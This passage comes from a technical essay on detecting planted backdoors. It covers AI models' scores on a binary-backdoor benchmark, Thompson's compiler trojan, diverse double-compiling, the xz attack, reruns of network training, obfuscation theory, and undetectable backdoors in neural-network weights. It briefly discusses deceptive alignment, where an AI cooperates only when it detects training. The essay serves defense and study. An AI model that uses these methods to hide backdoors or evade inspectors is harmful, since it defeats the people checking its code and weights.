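Another case resembles the Pvote reviewers' trouble staying suspicious. The experimenters added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that gives devices their network addresses, so that it would run any command contained in a certain kind of message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and identified that it ran commands, but concluded that this was probably the program's normal way of running scripts and did not check where the commands came from.

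Models also reported backdoors in clean programs 28 percent of the time on average, though rates varied widely between models. On the results page for the same benchmark, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a detection rate of 49 percent and a false-alarm rate of 17 percent. GPT-5.2-Codex detected 46 percent at its highest effort setting, with no false alarms. It detected only 9 percent at its ordinary setting, so a poor score may partly reflect how long a model worked. The page lists 26 models, but none from later in 2026. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, few of them clean programs, so a model with no false alarms here may still produce some when tested on thousands of clean programs.

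False alarms matter because backdoors are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 programs contain one. An inspector with Gemini's detection and false-alarm rates would find about 5 of them and also flag about 1,700 clean programs, so fewer than 1 alarm in 300 would be real. Grabowski and colleagues say practical use would require a false-alarm rate below 0.001 percent.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, an automatic tool that comes much closer to that, at least for one class of backdoor. Lily looks for backdoors by running two versions of a program and comparing their behavior. For ten minutes, it feeds the new version mutated inputs and records which services each run requests from the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input leads to a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version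 and that the old version does not make on the same input. Lily uses the source code only after an alarm, when it points maintainers to the suspicious lines based on the differences between the two versions.

| What Lily examined | Backdoored samples | Detected | Clean samples | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single changes | 13 | 90% | 432 | 0.2% |
| Whole releases | 50 | 83% | 50 | 4.3% |

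The backdoors came from an existing collection of real and artificial cases from 13 projects, and nobody had written them to evade Lily. Kokkonis and colleagues consider five ways to evade it and argue that each takes substantial effort and exposes the attacker to more risk.

Lily's method relies on the planted behavior requesting something unusual from the operating system. That is a fair assumption for a backdoor that gives a stranger control of a server, but not for flaws that only make a program compute the wrong answer. Åkesson's warhead detector makes the same requests whether its "yes" is true or false, and a voting program can add a vote to the wrong total without any unusual request. To catch such flaws, an inspector still needs to know what the right answer would have been.

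## Malicious behavior added by the compiler and the build process

A compiler or another tool can add malicious code to a program, so even someone who understands every line of the source code can end up running it. In 2015, attackers got iPhone developers to use a doctored copy of Xcode, Apple's software for writing apps. The copy added malicious code to the apps as they were built, so the developers could not have found it by rereading their own code. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* cites an estimate of more than 4,000 infected apps, including WeChat.

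Developers who had used a tampered copy of Xcode could download the genuine version and rebuild their apps. A more sophisticated compiler trojan survives even when its victims rebuild the compiler itself from clean source.

### Thompson's compiler trojan

Karger and Schell (1974) tested Multics, an early operating system, for the US Air Force, and described in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* how its compiler could add backdoors to it. Recompiling a system from source removes any tampering with its binaries (compiled programs), but the compiler could insert a backdoor whenever it compiled a sensitive part of the system. The Multics compiler was written in PL/1, the language it compiled, so it could also insert the backdoor into every new copy of itself. Karger and Schell estimated that a compiler backdoor would cost about five times as much as simpler backdoors, which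 they priced at under $4,000.

Karger and Schell also planted an ordinary, harmless backdoor in the Multics development system at MIT, and the manufacturer shipped it to the Pentagon. They recall in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that nobody found it until about a year after their report came out, even though the report contained a hint.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built a compiler trojan of this kind and explained it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He credited the idea to an Air Force document he could no longer identify, which was Karger and Schell's report.

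Thompson's target was the Unix C compiler, which was itself written in C. Building a new version of such a compiler requires an older binary, which can pass on something that is no longer in the source. Thompson gives an innocent example. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. To add this feature, he first put the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiled it. He could then replace the 11 with `\v`, because the new binary already translated `\v` correctly. Every later compiler gets the 11 from the one before it, although the number no longer appears in the source.

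The trojan passes itself on in the same way. It has three parts:

1. **Self-reproduction.** Thompson started with a program that outputs its own source text. Such a program stores the text as data and uses the data twice, to print the code and to print the data itself. It can carry any other code along.
2. **The login program.** He changed the compiler so that, when it recognized the source of the Unix login program, it produced a version that also accepted a password he had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source at this point would have seen the change.
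3. **The compiler.** He added code that recognized the compiler's own source and used self-reproduction to insert both changes again.

Thompson compiled the modified source once, installed the result as the official compiler and restored the clean source. After that, compiling the clean source produced another trojaned compiler, which in turn produced a trojaned login program.

Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, got the code for the compiler backdoor from Thompson and ran it on a simulated machine. The code is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, and dates from 1975 or earlier. Thompson had let one other group at Bell Labs copy the backdoored compiler. That group noticed a problem only because a bug made the compiler grow by a byte each time it compiled itself. They eventually broke the self-reproduction, apparently without realizing what it was.

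A trojan like this has to recognize its targets. Thompson's code looked for particular lines of text, so a programmer who happened to rewrite one of them would have disabled it. But an attacker needs to recognize only the next few versions of one compiler, and these usually differ little from the current one. A reader's comment on LWN, a Linux news site, correctly argues that the attack is impossible in general because no program can recognize every possible compiler, but this doesn't rule out an attack on a single compiler.

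### Diverse double-compiling step by step

Henry Spencer, a programmer, suggested a defense in a few sentences, and Wheeler developed it in his thesis, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The inspector needs the suspect compiler's binary, its published source and a second compiler that can compile this source. If the suspect compiler was built from its own source, as many are, diverse double-compiling has three steps:

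1. Compile the published source with the second compiler. Call the result X.
2. Compile the same source with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with the suspect binary, bit for bit.

If an older version with different source built the suspect compiler, the inspector uses that older source in step 1.

X will almost certainly differ from the suspect binary, because two compilers rarely translate a program into the same bytes. But a correct translation preserves what the program does, so if the suspect binary is also a correct translation of the source, it and X must produce the same output from the same input. In step 2 that input is the compiler's source, so Y should be identical to the suspect binary. If the suspect binary contains a trojan that is not in the source, neither X nor Y contains it, and Y does not match the suspect binary.

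Thompson's compiler makes a convenient example. In Cox's rerun, the clean binary was 10,724 bytes long and the trojaned one 12,918. An inspector with an independent C compiler would have obtained these results:

| Step | Suspect is clean | Suspect is trojaned |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect compiles the clean source | 10,724 bytes, identical to suspect | 12,918 bytes, identical to suspect |
| Second compiler compiles the clean source | X | X |
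| X compiles the clean source | Y, 10,724 bytes | Y, 10,724 bytes |
| Compare Y with suspect | Identical | Different |

The first row is a common test in which a compiler rebuilds itself. The trojaned compiler passes it, because it faithfully reproduces its trojan.

The method assumes that the compiler under test is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output, and that the second compiler interprets the source as its authors intended. It also assumes that neither the second compiler nor the machine that runs the test contains a trojan that affects these compilations, although the second compiler can be slow or even malicious in other ways. If both compilers carry the same trojan, the comparison will wrongly succeed.

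Wheeler used an automatic theorem prover to show that, under his assumptions, a match means the binary corresponds to the source, and that an uncorrupted compiler always produces a match. A mismatch shows only that some assumption failed, and finding which one can take a long time.

### What Wheeler tested and what a match leaves open

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. Two were small Lisp compilers. The clean one passed, and the one with a trojan failed. The differences between the binaries exposed code that looked for a login program, which no compiler needs to do.

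The other two were C compilers that contained no malicious code, but both failed the test at first. The smaller one, tcc, stored a 10-byte number in 12 bytes without setting the last two, so their values could vary. According to its documentation, GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux systems, rebuilt itself completely in each stage, but its build scripts reused an old copy of one library. After Wheeler fixed these problems, both compilers matched their rebuilt copies. He used Intel's compiler as the second compiler for checking GCC.

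He had to build his own GCC binary for the test because the makers of Fedora, a version of Linux, had not recorded enough about how they built theirs. The test showed that the method works on a large compiler, but it did not check the copy of GCC that Fedora's users were running.

A match in diverse double-compiling shows only that the binary corresponds to the source. If the source contains underhanded code, the binary contains the same flaw and the comparison still succeeds. The technique makes reviewing source code worthwhile but does not replace the review.

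That review must cover every version of the compiler, because an attacker could add a trojan to the source of version 2 and remove it from the source of version 3. If version 2 compiled version 3, the trojan can survive in version 3's binary. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack and recommends testing every release before using it as a compiler.

### Reproducible builds and small seeds

For most programs, checking a binary means rebuilding it from source and comparing the results. Ordinary builds often fail this test because they record the time, the user's name or the directory. Reproducible builds remove these differences, so independent people can check whether a distributor's binary came from the published source. Such a check would expose a break-in at the build machine. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, malware in the company's build process inserted a backdoor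 into its network-management software.

Large software distributors have begun to adopt the practice. Reproducible Builds (2025), the project that coordinates much of this work, announced in July 2025 that SUSE had made it an official goal for its enterprise version of Linux. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian, another major version of Linux, would block new packages that nobody can reproduce. Borisov's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that more than 98 percent of builds for the next release already passed. Reproducible Builds (2026) notes that Debian now tries to reproduce the packages it distributes. Debian's earlier tests built a package twice and compared the results, so they could not reveal a compromised build machine.

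Python packages are much less reproducible. The project's July report, Reproducible Builds (2026), summarizes a study of 12,180 popular releases in which two automatic tools produced identical files in only 15.4 and 19.1 percent of their rebuilds. When the researchers discounted the many differences that looked harmless, they could accept 60.2 and 78.9 percent of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. But Wheeler warns that showing a difference is harmless can be extremely difficult when an adversary may have put it there.

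Reproducibility can also be lost over time. Another study in the July report tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid app store had once reproduced exactly. The researchers could still rebuild 83 percent of them, and 94 percent of those rebuilds matched, so 78 percent of all the versions were still reproducible. Most failures to rebuild came from missing components.

Reproducible builds do not expose a trojan in a compiler that everyone shares, because every rebuild contains the same malicious code. Bootstrappable builds address this by starting from a binary "seed" small enough for a person to check by hand. A reader's comment on LWN's *Compiling Rust with GCC* (2022) outlines a chain in which a tiny assembler builds a better one, which leads to a simple C compiler, a very old GCC and finally a modern GCC. In 2023 the developers of Guix, a Linux system, reduced their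 seed to 357 bytes, though the build still needs a working computer with an operating system kernel.

As far as Wheeler knows, GNU Mes, a small C compiler in that chain, was the first real binary on which anyone else publicly used diverse double-compiling. Its developers got identical results on three Linux systems with three versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomed this but noted that the systems shared a lot of software. Helix's *trust chain* describes a small project that repeats its whole chain, including a double-compile against GCC, after every change to its code.

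According to Cox, the developers of the programming language Go avoid the problem by ensuring that each version of the Go compiler can be built with an earlier one, back to a version written in C. The compiler never has to compile itself, so Cox concludes that a trojan like Thompson's could not hide in it. A trojan in the C compiler at the start of the chain could still infect the Go compiler, but it would have to recognize the Go compiler first.

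### AI-written compilers as a second compiler

Finding a suitable second compiler used to be hard. Intel's compiler could not compile any of the three newer versions of GCC that Wheeler tried, and writing a C compiler was a large project. In February 2026, Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. It has about 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

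Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, examined the result and concluded in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that the model had effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. This would be a serious weakness if the purpose were to catch design errors that compilers share. It matters less for finding a compiler trojan, which is in the suspect binary and not in the source code that the model learned from.

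The tools around the new compiler are a bigger concern. An assembler and a linker turn a compiler's output into a finished program. The new compiler's own assembler and linker were still unreliable when Carlini described it, and he used GCC's for his demonstration. If the trojan were in those tools, it could infect both sides of the comparison. The new compiler also needs an existing Rust compiler to build it, but an old trojan in that compiler would be unlikely to recognize a program written after the trojan was.

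Bugs in the second compiler matter less here than in everyday use. Jones (2026) notes in *N-version programming moves the goal posts* that an AI-written C compiler did very well on correct code and very badly on incorrect code, and the source of a working compiler is mostly correct. If the second compiler did mistranslate something, the likely result would be a mismatch, which would waste the inspector's time but not hide a trojan.

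AI has therefore made second compilers for C much cheaper, although Carlini does not list GCC among the programs his compiler can compile. An inspector could even commission a new compiler for one test and keep it secret, as Wheeler suggested, so that attackers could not prepare for it. Using the same model to write both the suspect compiler and the second one would be unwise, since a model that planted a trojan in one could plant it in the other.

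### The xz backdoor

An attack on xz got around all of these checks. xz is a compression program, and most Linux systems include its library. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes for about two years and became one of the project's maintainers, with the authority to publish releases. Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that affected SSH, the standard way to log in to a computer remotely.

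The malicious code was in two files that looked like test data. Developers test compression programs on damaged and unusual files, which nobody expects to be able to read. These files were in the public repository, where reviewers normally look, but they did nothing by themselves. The script that activated them was only in the release archives, the bundles of source code that distributors download. These archives often contain automatically generated scripts that aren't in the repository, so an extra one did not stand out. When a distributor built xz for certain Linux systems, the script extracted compiled code from the test files and added it to the library.

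On some of these systems, the SSH server loads the xz library indirectly. The backdoor intercepted the server's check of a login key and ran any command signed with the attacker's signing key, which therefore served as a backdoor key.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while measuring performance on a test version of Debian. Logins over SSH were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to the xz library and published his findings on March 29, 2024, before the major Linux distributors put the backdoored versions into their stable releases.

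A reproducible build of xz would still have contained the backdoor, because everyone who rebuilt it from the release archive would have run the same script. Comparing the archive with the repository could have exposed the script, but inspectors would have had to sort through many innocent differences. The July report from Reproducible Builds describes a study that tried to match each release of 2,984 popular Python packages with the exact state of its repository. Matching by version label failed for 15 percent, leaving more than 10 million changes to audit. A tool that matched file contents cut this to under 65,000.

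### Rerunning the training of a network

Network weights resemble a binary. Their "source" is the training data, the training code and the random seed, a number from which the computer derives all the random choices in training. If a developer publishes all three, and an inspector reruns the training and gets exactly the same weights, the inspector knows that nobody edited the weights after training or secretly added other data.

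A match would not show that the training inputs are safe. If the data contain examples that teach the network to respond to a trigger, the rerun will teach it the same response. Large language models learn from far more text than anyone could read, so reviewing their training data is harder than reviewing a compiler's source code. The seed also needs scrutiny, because a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor through the random numbers. If an earlier model wrote some of the data, the inspector faces a version of Thompson's problem, because rerunning only the last stage means trusting the earlier model.

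Exact reruns are also difficult because the rounding that Stephen Dolan's warhead detector exploited makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In standard 8-byte arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. The processors used for training split large sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time, and the small differences can grow over many training steps. Software can force a fixed order, though this usually slows training. The same code can then produce identical weights on the same kind of hardware, but the weights may differ on another processor or software version.

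Exact reruns are therefore realistic for small networks if the developers kept complete records. For the largest models, an inspector would need similar hardware, enough money to pay for the training again, and the training data, which most developers do not publish. Cryptographic proofs of correct training could in principle replace the rerun, but like a rerun, they would not show whether the data had been manipulated.

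Diverse double-compiling is also hard to apply to neural network training. It works because two correct compilers, given the same source, produce programs that behave identically. Two untampered training systems would round differently and produce different weights. The inspector would therefore have to accept approximate matches, and a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding differences might also let a backdoor through.

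Developers often compile a trained network to make it run faster. According to dybilar's *On Trusting Semantic-Level Trust*, Simin Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that compiling can activate a hidden backdoor in a network that had behaved normally in every earlier test. Even an inspector who has reproduced the weights exactly must therefore test the compiled network that people will use.

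## What obfuscation theory says about programs open to inspection

An inspector who has a program's full source code, and knows that the compiler translated it faithfully, still has to work out what the code does. Results from computability theory and cryptography limit how much any general method can help.

### Rice's theorem and what it leaves checkable

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behavior, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever approves an improper loan. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, and anyone can check whether the text contains the word "if".

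The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a loan program ever approves a forbidden request. For any program M, we could write a loan program that runs M and then approves every request. This program would approve a forbidden request if and only if M finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

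The theorem rules out a single method that is always right about every program, but an inspector can still prove that the five-line loan rule is correct. A checker may also answer "don't know", and the inspector can reject every program that gets this answer. The Linux kernel does this with eBPF programs, which are small programs that users load into it. A verifier refuses any that it cannot show to be safe. The drawback is that honest programmers must write in a form that the checker can handle.

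Rice's theorem does not apply to a program with a time limit and a fixed number of possible inputs, because someone could in principle try every input. Theorists usually model such programs as circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Checking a circuit can still take too long, because nobody knows an efficient way to decide, for every circuit, whether any input makes it output 1. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient way exists.

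In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) observe that results like these seem to mean that the only useful thing to do with a program is run it. They prove that this is false for some programs.

### Why ideal obfuscation is impossible

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. In work first presented in 2001, Barak and colleagues called the ideal a "virtual black box". Anything an inspector could efficiently compute from the obfuscated text, they could also compute by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs, so having the text would give them no advantage over running tests.

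No obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. The proof uses a program that can run on its own text. Choose two secret random strings, *a* and *b*, each 128 bits long, and write two small programs:

- C outputs *b* if its input is *a*, and zeros otherwise.
- D takes another program as its input, runs that program on *a*, and outputs 1 if the result is *b*.

C and D can be combined into one program with a switch that selects between them. Anyone who has the program's text, however scrambled, can set the switch each way to get working copies of both, then run D on C, which outputs 1. If a program that always outputs zeros replaces C, the same steps almost certainly give 0. Anyone with the text can therefore tell which of the two combined programs it is.

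Someone who can only submit inputs cannot tell, because they would have to guess *a* or give D a program that happens to turn *a* into *b*. Each attempt succeeds with probability 2^−128, so at a billion attempts per second the search would take about 10^22 years.

The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time and needs to hide only one bit of information. Barak and colleagues also constructed programs whose original source anyone can recover from any other program that computes the same function. They concede that their examples are contrived. The theorem shows that some programs cannot be obfuscated, but a malicious maker would avoid those. Barak and colleagues also suggested weaker definitions of obfuscation that their proof does not rule out, and one of these has become central to cryptography.

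### Indistinguishability obfuscation and a branch nobody can reach

An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient algorithm that rewrites a circuit while preserving its function exactly. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions.

Indistinguishability obfuscation would be easy to achieve if it didn't have to be efficient. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a method that lists all circuits of the same size that compute the same function and outputs the first in alphabetical order. Two equivalent circuits then produce the same obfuscated circuit, but the search takes exponential time. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), Goldwasser and Rothblum established in 2007 that an efficient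 version would be, in a precise sense, the best possible obfuscator.

The definition may seem useless for hiding planted behavior, because it covers only programs that do the same thing. A branch that nobody can find an input for closes the gap. Suppose the bank's loan program accepts an extra 128-bit "note" with each application. Let G be a pseudorandom generator, which stretches 128 random bits into 256 bits that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random ones. Cryptographers can build such a generator from any one-way function. Now take three programs of equal length:

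| Program | Extra line | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Filler with no effect | Applies the loan rule |
| Dead branch | Approve if G(note) = Y, where Y is a random 256-bit number | Applies the loan rule, because almost certainly no note produces Y |
| Live branch | The same line, but the maker chose a secret note *s* and set Y = G(*s*) | Applies the loan rule, but approves any request that comes with *s* |

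G has at most 2^128 outputs among 2^256 possible numbers, so a random Y is an output of G with probability at most 2^−128. The honest and dead-branch programs therefore almost certainly compute the same function, and after obfuscation no efficient test can tell them apart. The dead-branch and live-branch programs differ only in Y, and a test that separated them would also distinguish G's output from random numbers. So no efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated live-branch program from the obfuscated honest one, even when given the full text of both. The secret note is a backdoor key. Researchers have since extended this kind of argument to neural networks.

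Without obfuscation, nobody could find the secret note either. But a reader would see the extra line and could ask what it was for.

### Assumptions and cost

For years, every proposed indistinguishability obfuscator relied on assumptions that its designers had invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. There are four:

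- **SXDH.** In certain pairs of algebraic groups, of the kind used in elliptic-curve cryptography, nobody who sees *g*^*x* and *g*^*y* can efficiently distinguish *g*^(*xy*) from a random element.
- **Learning with errors.** Nobody can efficiently distinguish the results of linear equations from random numbers if every result contains a small error.
- **Learning parity with noise, over large fields.** The same is true if most results are exact and a small fraction contain a completely random error.
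- **Local pseudorandom generators.** There are pseudorandom generators that stretch their input substantially even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

The construction assumes that these problems resist even some attackers who have more than polynomial time. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) point out in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* that the construction is not secure against a large quantum computer, which would break SXDH. In *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say the main open question in the area is whether any obfuscator can resist quantum attacks. All the lattice-based candidates rely on new assumptions, many of which have already been broken.

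The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026 have not clearly changed this. Jain and colleagues use learning with errors on unstructured lattices, which Anthropic's quantum algorithm does not affect. CIRG found that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. Goldwasser says the weaknesses that AI companies have disclosed only privately are separate from the lattice work. There is no public information on whether those weaknesses affect SXDH.

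Running time is the more immediate barrier. In *Obfuscation*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) writes that the schemes with the best security proofs have running times above λ^10, where λ measures the security level and is usually 100 or 120. At λ = 100, that factor alone is 10^20. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, he estimates that such a scheme would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer design called Diamond iO needs far less computation but relies on less tested assumptions, and it is still too slow to use.

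*Obfuscation (Part III)* (Vitalik, 2026) describes a third approach, local mixing, which adds junk gates to a circuit and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with equivalent ones. Its security does not reduce to any standard mathematical problem, and earlier attempts of this sort failed. Its designers hope that AI will speed up the cycle of attack and repair that took decades for ciphers.

Jain and Jin note in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence* that in all known general constructions, the security guarantee weakens exponentially with the length of the input. Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) further develop one way around this in *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, but it covers only pairs of programs whose equivalence has a formal proof. Obfuscating programs with short inputs is of little interest, because a table of all the answers would hide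 the program perfectly. For 64-bit inputs, that table would need about 1.8 × 10^19 entries. PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of a team trying to build a practical obfuscator, lists 64-bit inputs as a goal for 2026 and gives its progress as 10 percent.

Nobody can yet obfuscate a real loan program in this way. But if the assumptions hold, no efficient tool can find every backdoor in every program, even with access to the full text.

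### A game between attacker and defender

Judging a single input may be easier than judging a whole program. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who sees a program together with one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. A bank could run such a check on each application as it arrived. They define the task as a game:

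1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an honest function *f* from some class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, and may disagree on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, with equal probability, and must tell which. The defender has the function's complete description.

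A class is defendable if some method almost always wins when ε is small enough. Guessing wins half the time.

The random trigger is essential. With a class of locks that each open for exactly one code, an attacker who could choose *f* after seeing the trigger could make *f* the lock that opens for the trigger, and *f*\* a lock that opens for some other random code. The two locks disagree on the trigger, as the rules require. But whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender sees a lock with a random code and an input that does not open it, and can only guess which one it has.

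Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, as did whoever wrote the line about amounts ending in 4271. An attacker with this choice is at least as hard to beat as one without it, so the classes that Christiano and colleagues prove indefensible remain indefensible in practice. Their successful defenses may not work against such attackers.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if, and only if, ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of yes and no. Rules that only set a minimum income have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule approves the lower of two incomes and refuses the higher.

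The defender wins by relearning the function. The defender labels a batch of random inputs with the suspect function and learns a new function from them, keeping the batch small enough that it probably contains no input that triggers the backdoor. If the two functions disagree on the suspicious input, that counts as a vote to reject the input. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the majority vote. The learning step takes exponential time in general, but the defense is efficient for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn.

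### Circuits, decision trees and formulas

Polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The proof resembles the loan program with the unreachable branch. The honest function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. In the backdoored version, the attacker uses a "punctured" key, which works on every input except the trigger, and hardcodes the wrong answer for the trigger.

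The honest program can be turned into the backdoored one in two steps. The first swaps in the punctured key and writes in the right answer. The program still computes the same function, so obfuscation makes the two versions indistinguishable. The second step changes the right answer to the wrong one, which is also undetectable because the correct bit looks random to anyone with only the punctured key. No efficient defender can therefore do noticeably better than a coin toss. Detection would be easy with the original key, so records of how a program was made can matter more than its text.

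Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Christiano and colleagues' defense runs the tree only on the given input, counts the bits read on the way to the leaf, and rejects the input if there are too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random, and the backdoor may change the output on at most one input in 2^50. If the trigger passes through *d* questions in the honest tree and *d*′ in the backdoored tree, then at least one input in 2^(*d* + *d*′) follows the same two paths, and the trees' outputs differ on all of those inputs. So *d* + *d*′ must be at least 50. The attacker fixed the honest tree before the trigger was drawn at random, so the probability that the trigger reaches a leaf 25 or more questions deep in that tree is at most 1,000 / 2^25, or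 about 1 in 33,000. The trigger therefore almost certainly passes through more than 25 questions in the backdoored tree, which reveals the backdoor.

The guarantee requires uniformly random inputs, and loan applications are far from uniformly random. Small trees also cannot compute much. A tree needs 2^30 leaves, about a billion, to determine whether 30 bits contain an odd number of ones, while an ordinary program needs only a short loop.

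Boolean formulas, which combine input bits with AND and OR, are an unsettled case between trees and circuits. Looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination of signals can fail to catch a trigger, as a counterexample that Thomas Read found and Christiano and colleagues present shows. The original formula outputs 1 if the last two of *n* bits are both 1. The backdoored formula also outputs 1 if every bit except the last is 1. Written plainly, the backdoored formula contains a part that is true for only one random input in 2^(*n*−1), which would stand out. Read rearranged the formula so that every gate receives every combination of signals at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in its plain form exposes the backdoor again, but nobody knows whether an efficient defense exists for all formulas.

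A person can print out a circuit, a formula or a tree and follow it one step at a time, but being readable as text does not by itself guarantee the inspector anything. Trees are easier to defend because their form is so restrictive. A general-purpose language such as C or Python can express any circuit, so a synthesizer that may write any program in such a language is indefensible. Requiring small trees or short lists of rules would help the inspector, but many useful programs have no short version in those forms.

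Christiano and colleagues studied the problem because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. They acknowledge that in that case the trigger is not chosen at random. They also doubt defenses that relearn the function, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They are more hopeful about methods like the depth check, which examine how a program arrived at its answer, but they know of few examples.

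### Rejecting code that nobody can read

Barak and colleagues reprint a program by Frans van Dorsselaer that translates text into Morse code and won the 1998 International Obfuscated C Code Contest. It is a dense block of punctuation and single letters, hard to understand at a glance. Obfuscated code like this hides what it does, but a reviewer can see that it is unreadable and reject it. Åkesson's warhead detector, by contrast, is dangerous because it looks correct.

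This rule would work even against a perfect obfuscator. The proof about the loan program compares an obfuscated backdoored program with an obfuscated honest one, so a reviewer who rejects both avoids the backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable only where honest programmers also submit obfuscated programs. Some do, for instance to stop users from modifying a game, and the rule would reject their programs too.

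Rejecting unreadable code is practical when an honest author can easily supply a readable version and someone has time to read it. Both were true of Pvote, and both are usually true of a small change to the Linux kernel. But the rule must also cover data. The xz backdoor, for example, was in test files that nobody expected to be able to read. If reviewers apply the rule strictly to data, they must reject the weights of every large neural network, and any program that relies on one.

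The rule is harder to uphold for large machine-written programs. Barak and colleagues remark that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs", and that programmers have to work to make their code intelligible. If a synthesizer is rewarded only for correct, fast programs, its training does not push it to make them readable. Its developers could require readable output, but they might lose some speed or capability that a competitor without this requirement would keep.

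Even readable output can be too long to read. At the pace of the Pvote reviewers, one person would need about ten years of full-time work to review Carlini's AI-written C compiler, which took two weeks to produce. Checking each function separately would be faster, but it could miss malicious behavior like that in Åkesson's program, where every file was correct by itself. A project of this size would have to reject nearly everything or exempt the parts that nobody has time to read. If it exempted them, a malicious maker could hide the behavior there, as Jia Tan did with the test files.

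## How a backdoor key is hidden in a network's weights

Inspectors cannot reject a neural network just for being unreadable, because honestly trained networks are unreadable too. Some training methods deliberately fill part of the network with random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a malicious trainer can replace those numbers with others that look just as random but contain a backdoor. They also described a simpler backdoor that can be added to any classifier, but it is undetectable only to inspectors who cannot look inside the classifier.

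### What counts as an undetectable backdoor

The definitions start from an honest training algorithm, Train. It takes labeled examples and returns a classifier *h*, which outputs +1 or −1 (say, approve or refuse). Train may make random choices, so it can return different classifiers from the same data. The reference distribution is the probability distribution over these classifiers.

A backdoor is a pair of efficient algorithms:

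- Backdoor takes the same kind of examples as Train and returns a classifier *h*\* together with a backdoor key.
- Activate takes an input *x* and the key, and returns an input *x*′ within a fixed distance of *x* for which *h*\* gives the opposite answer.

A tester receives a classifier produced by either Train or Backdoor and guesses which one produced it. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester is almost equally likely to answer "backdoored" in both cases. Specifically, the difference between the two probabilities must shrink faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and every other fixed power of 1/*n* as the security parameter *n* grows.

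A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honest one by submitting inputs and seeing the answers. It is white-box undetectable, a much stronger property, if no efficient test can do so even with every weight and the training data. In both cases, the backdoored classifier must be about as accurate as an honest one, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test.

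Non-replicability is a separate property that limits what people can learn from seeing the backdoor in use. Suppose an outsider has the backdoored classifier and can ask the key holder to alter as many inputs as they like. The backdoor is non-replicable if this makes the outsider at most negligibly better at producing a new altered input than someone who has only the classifier. The definition makes this comparison because many classifiers have natural adversarial examples, which people may find without any help.

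### A signature check beside the classifier

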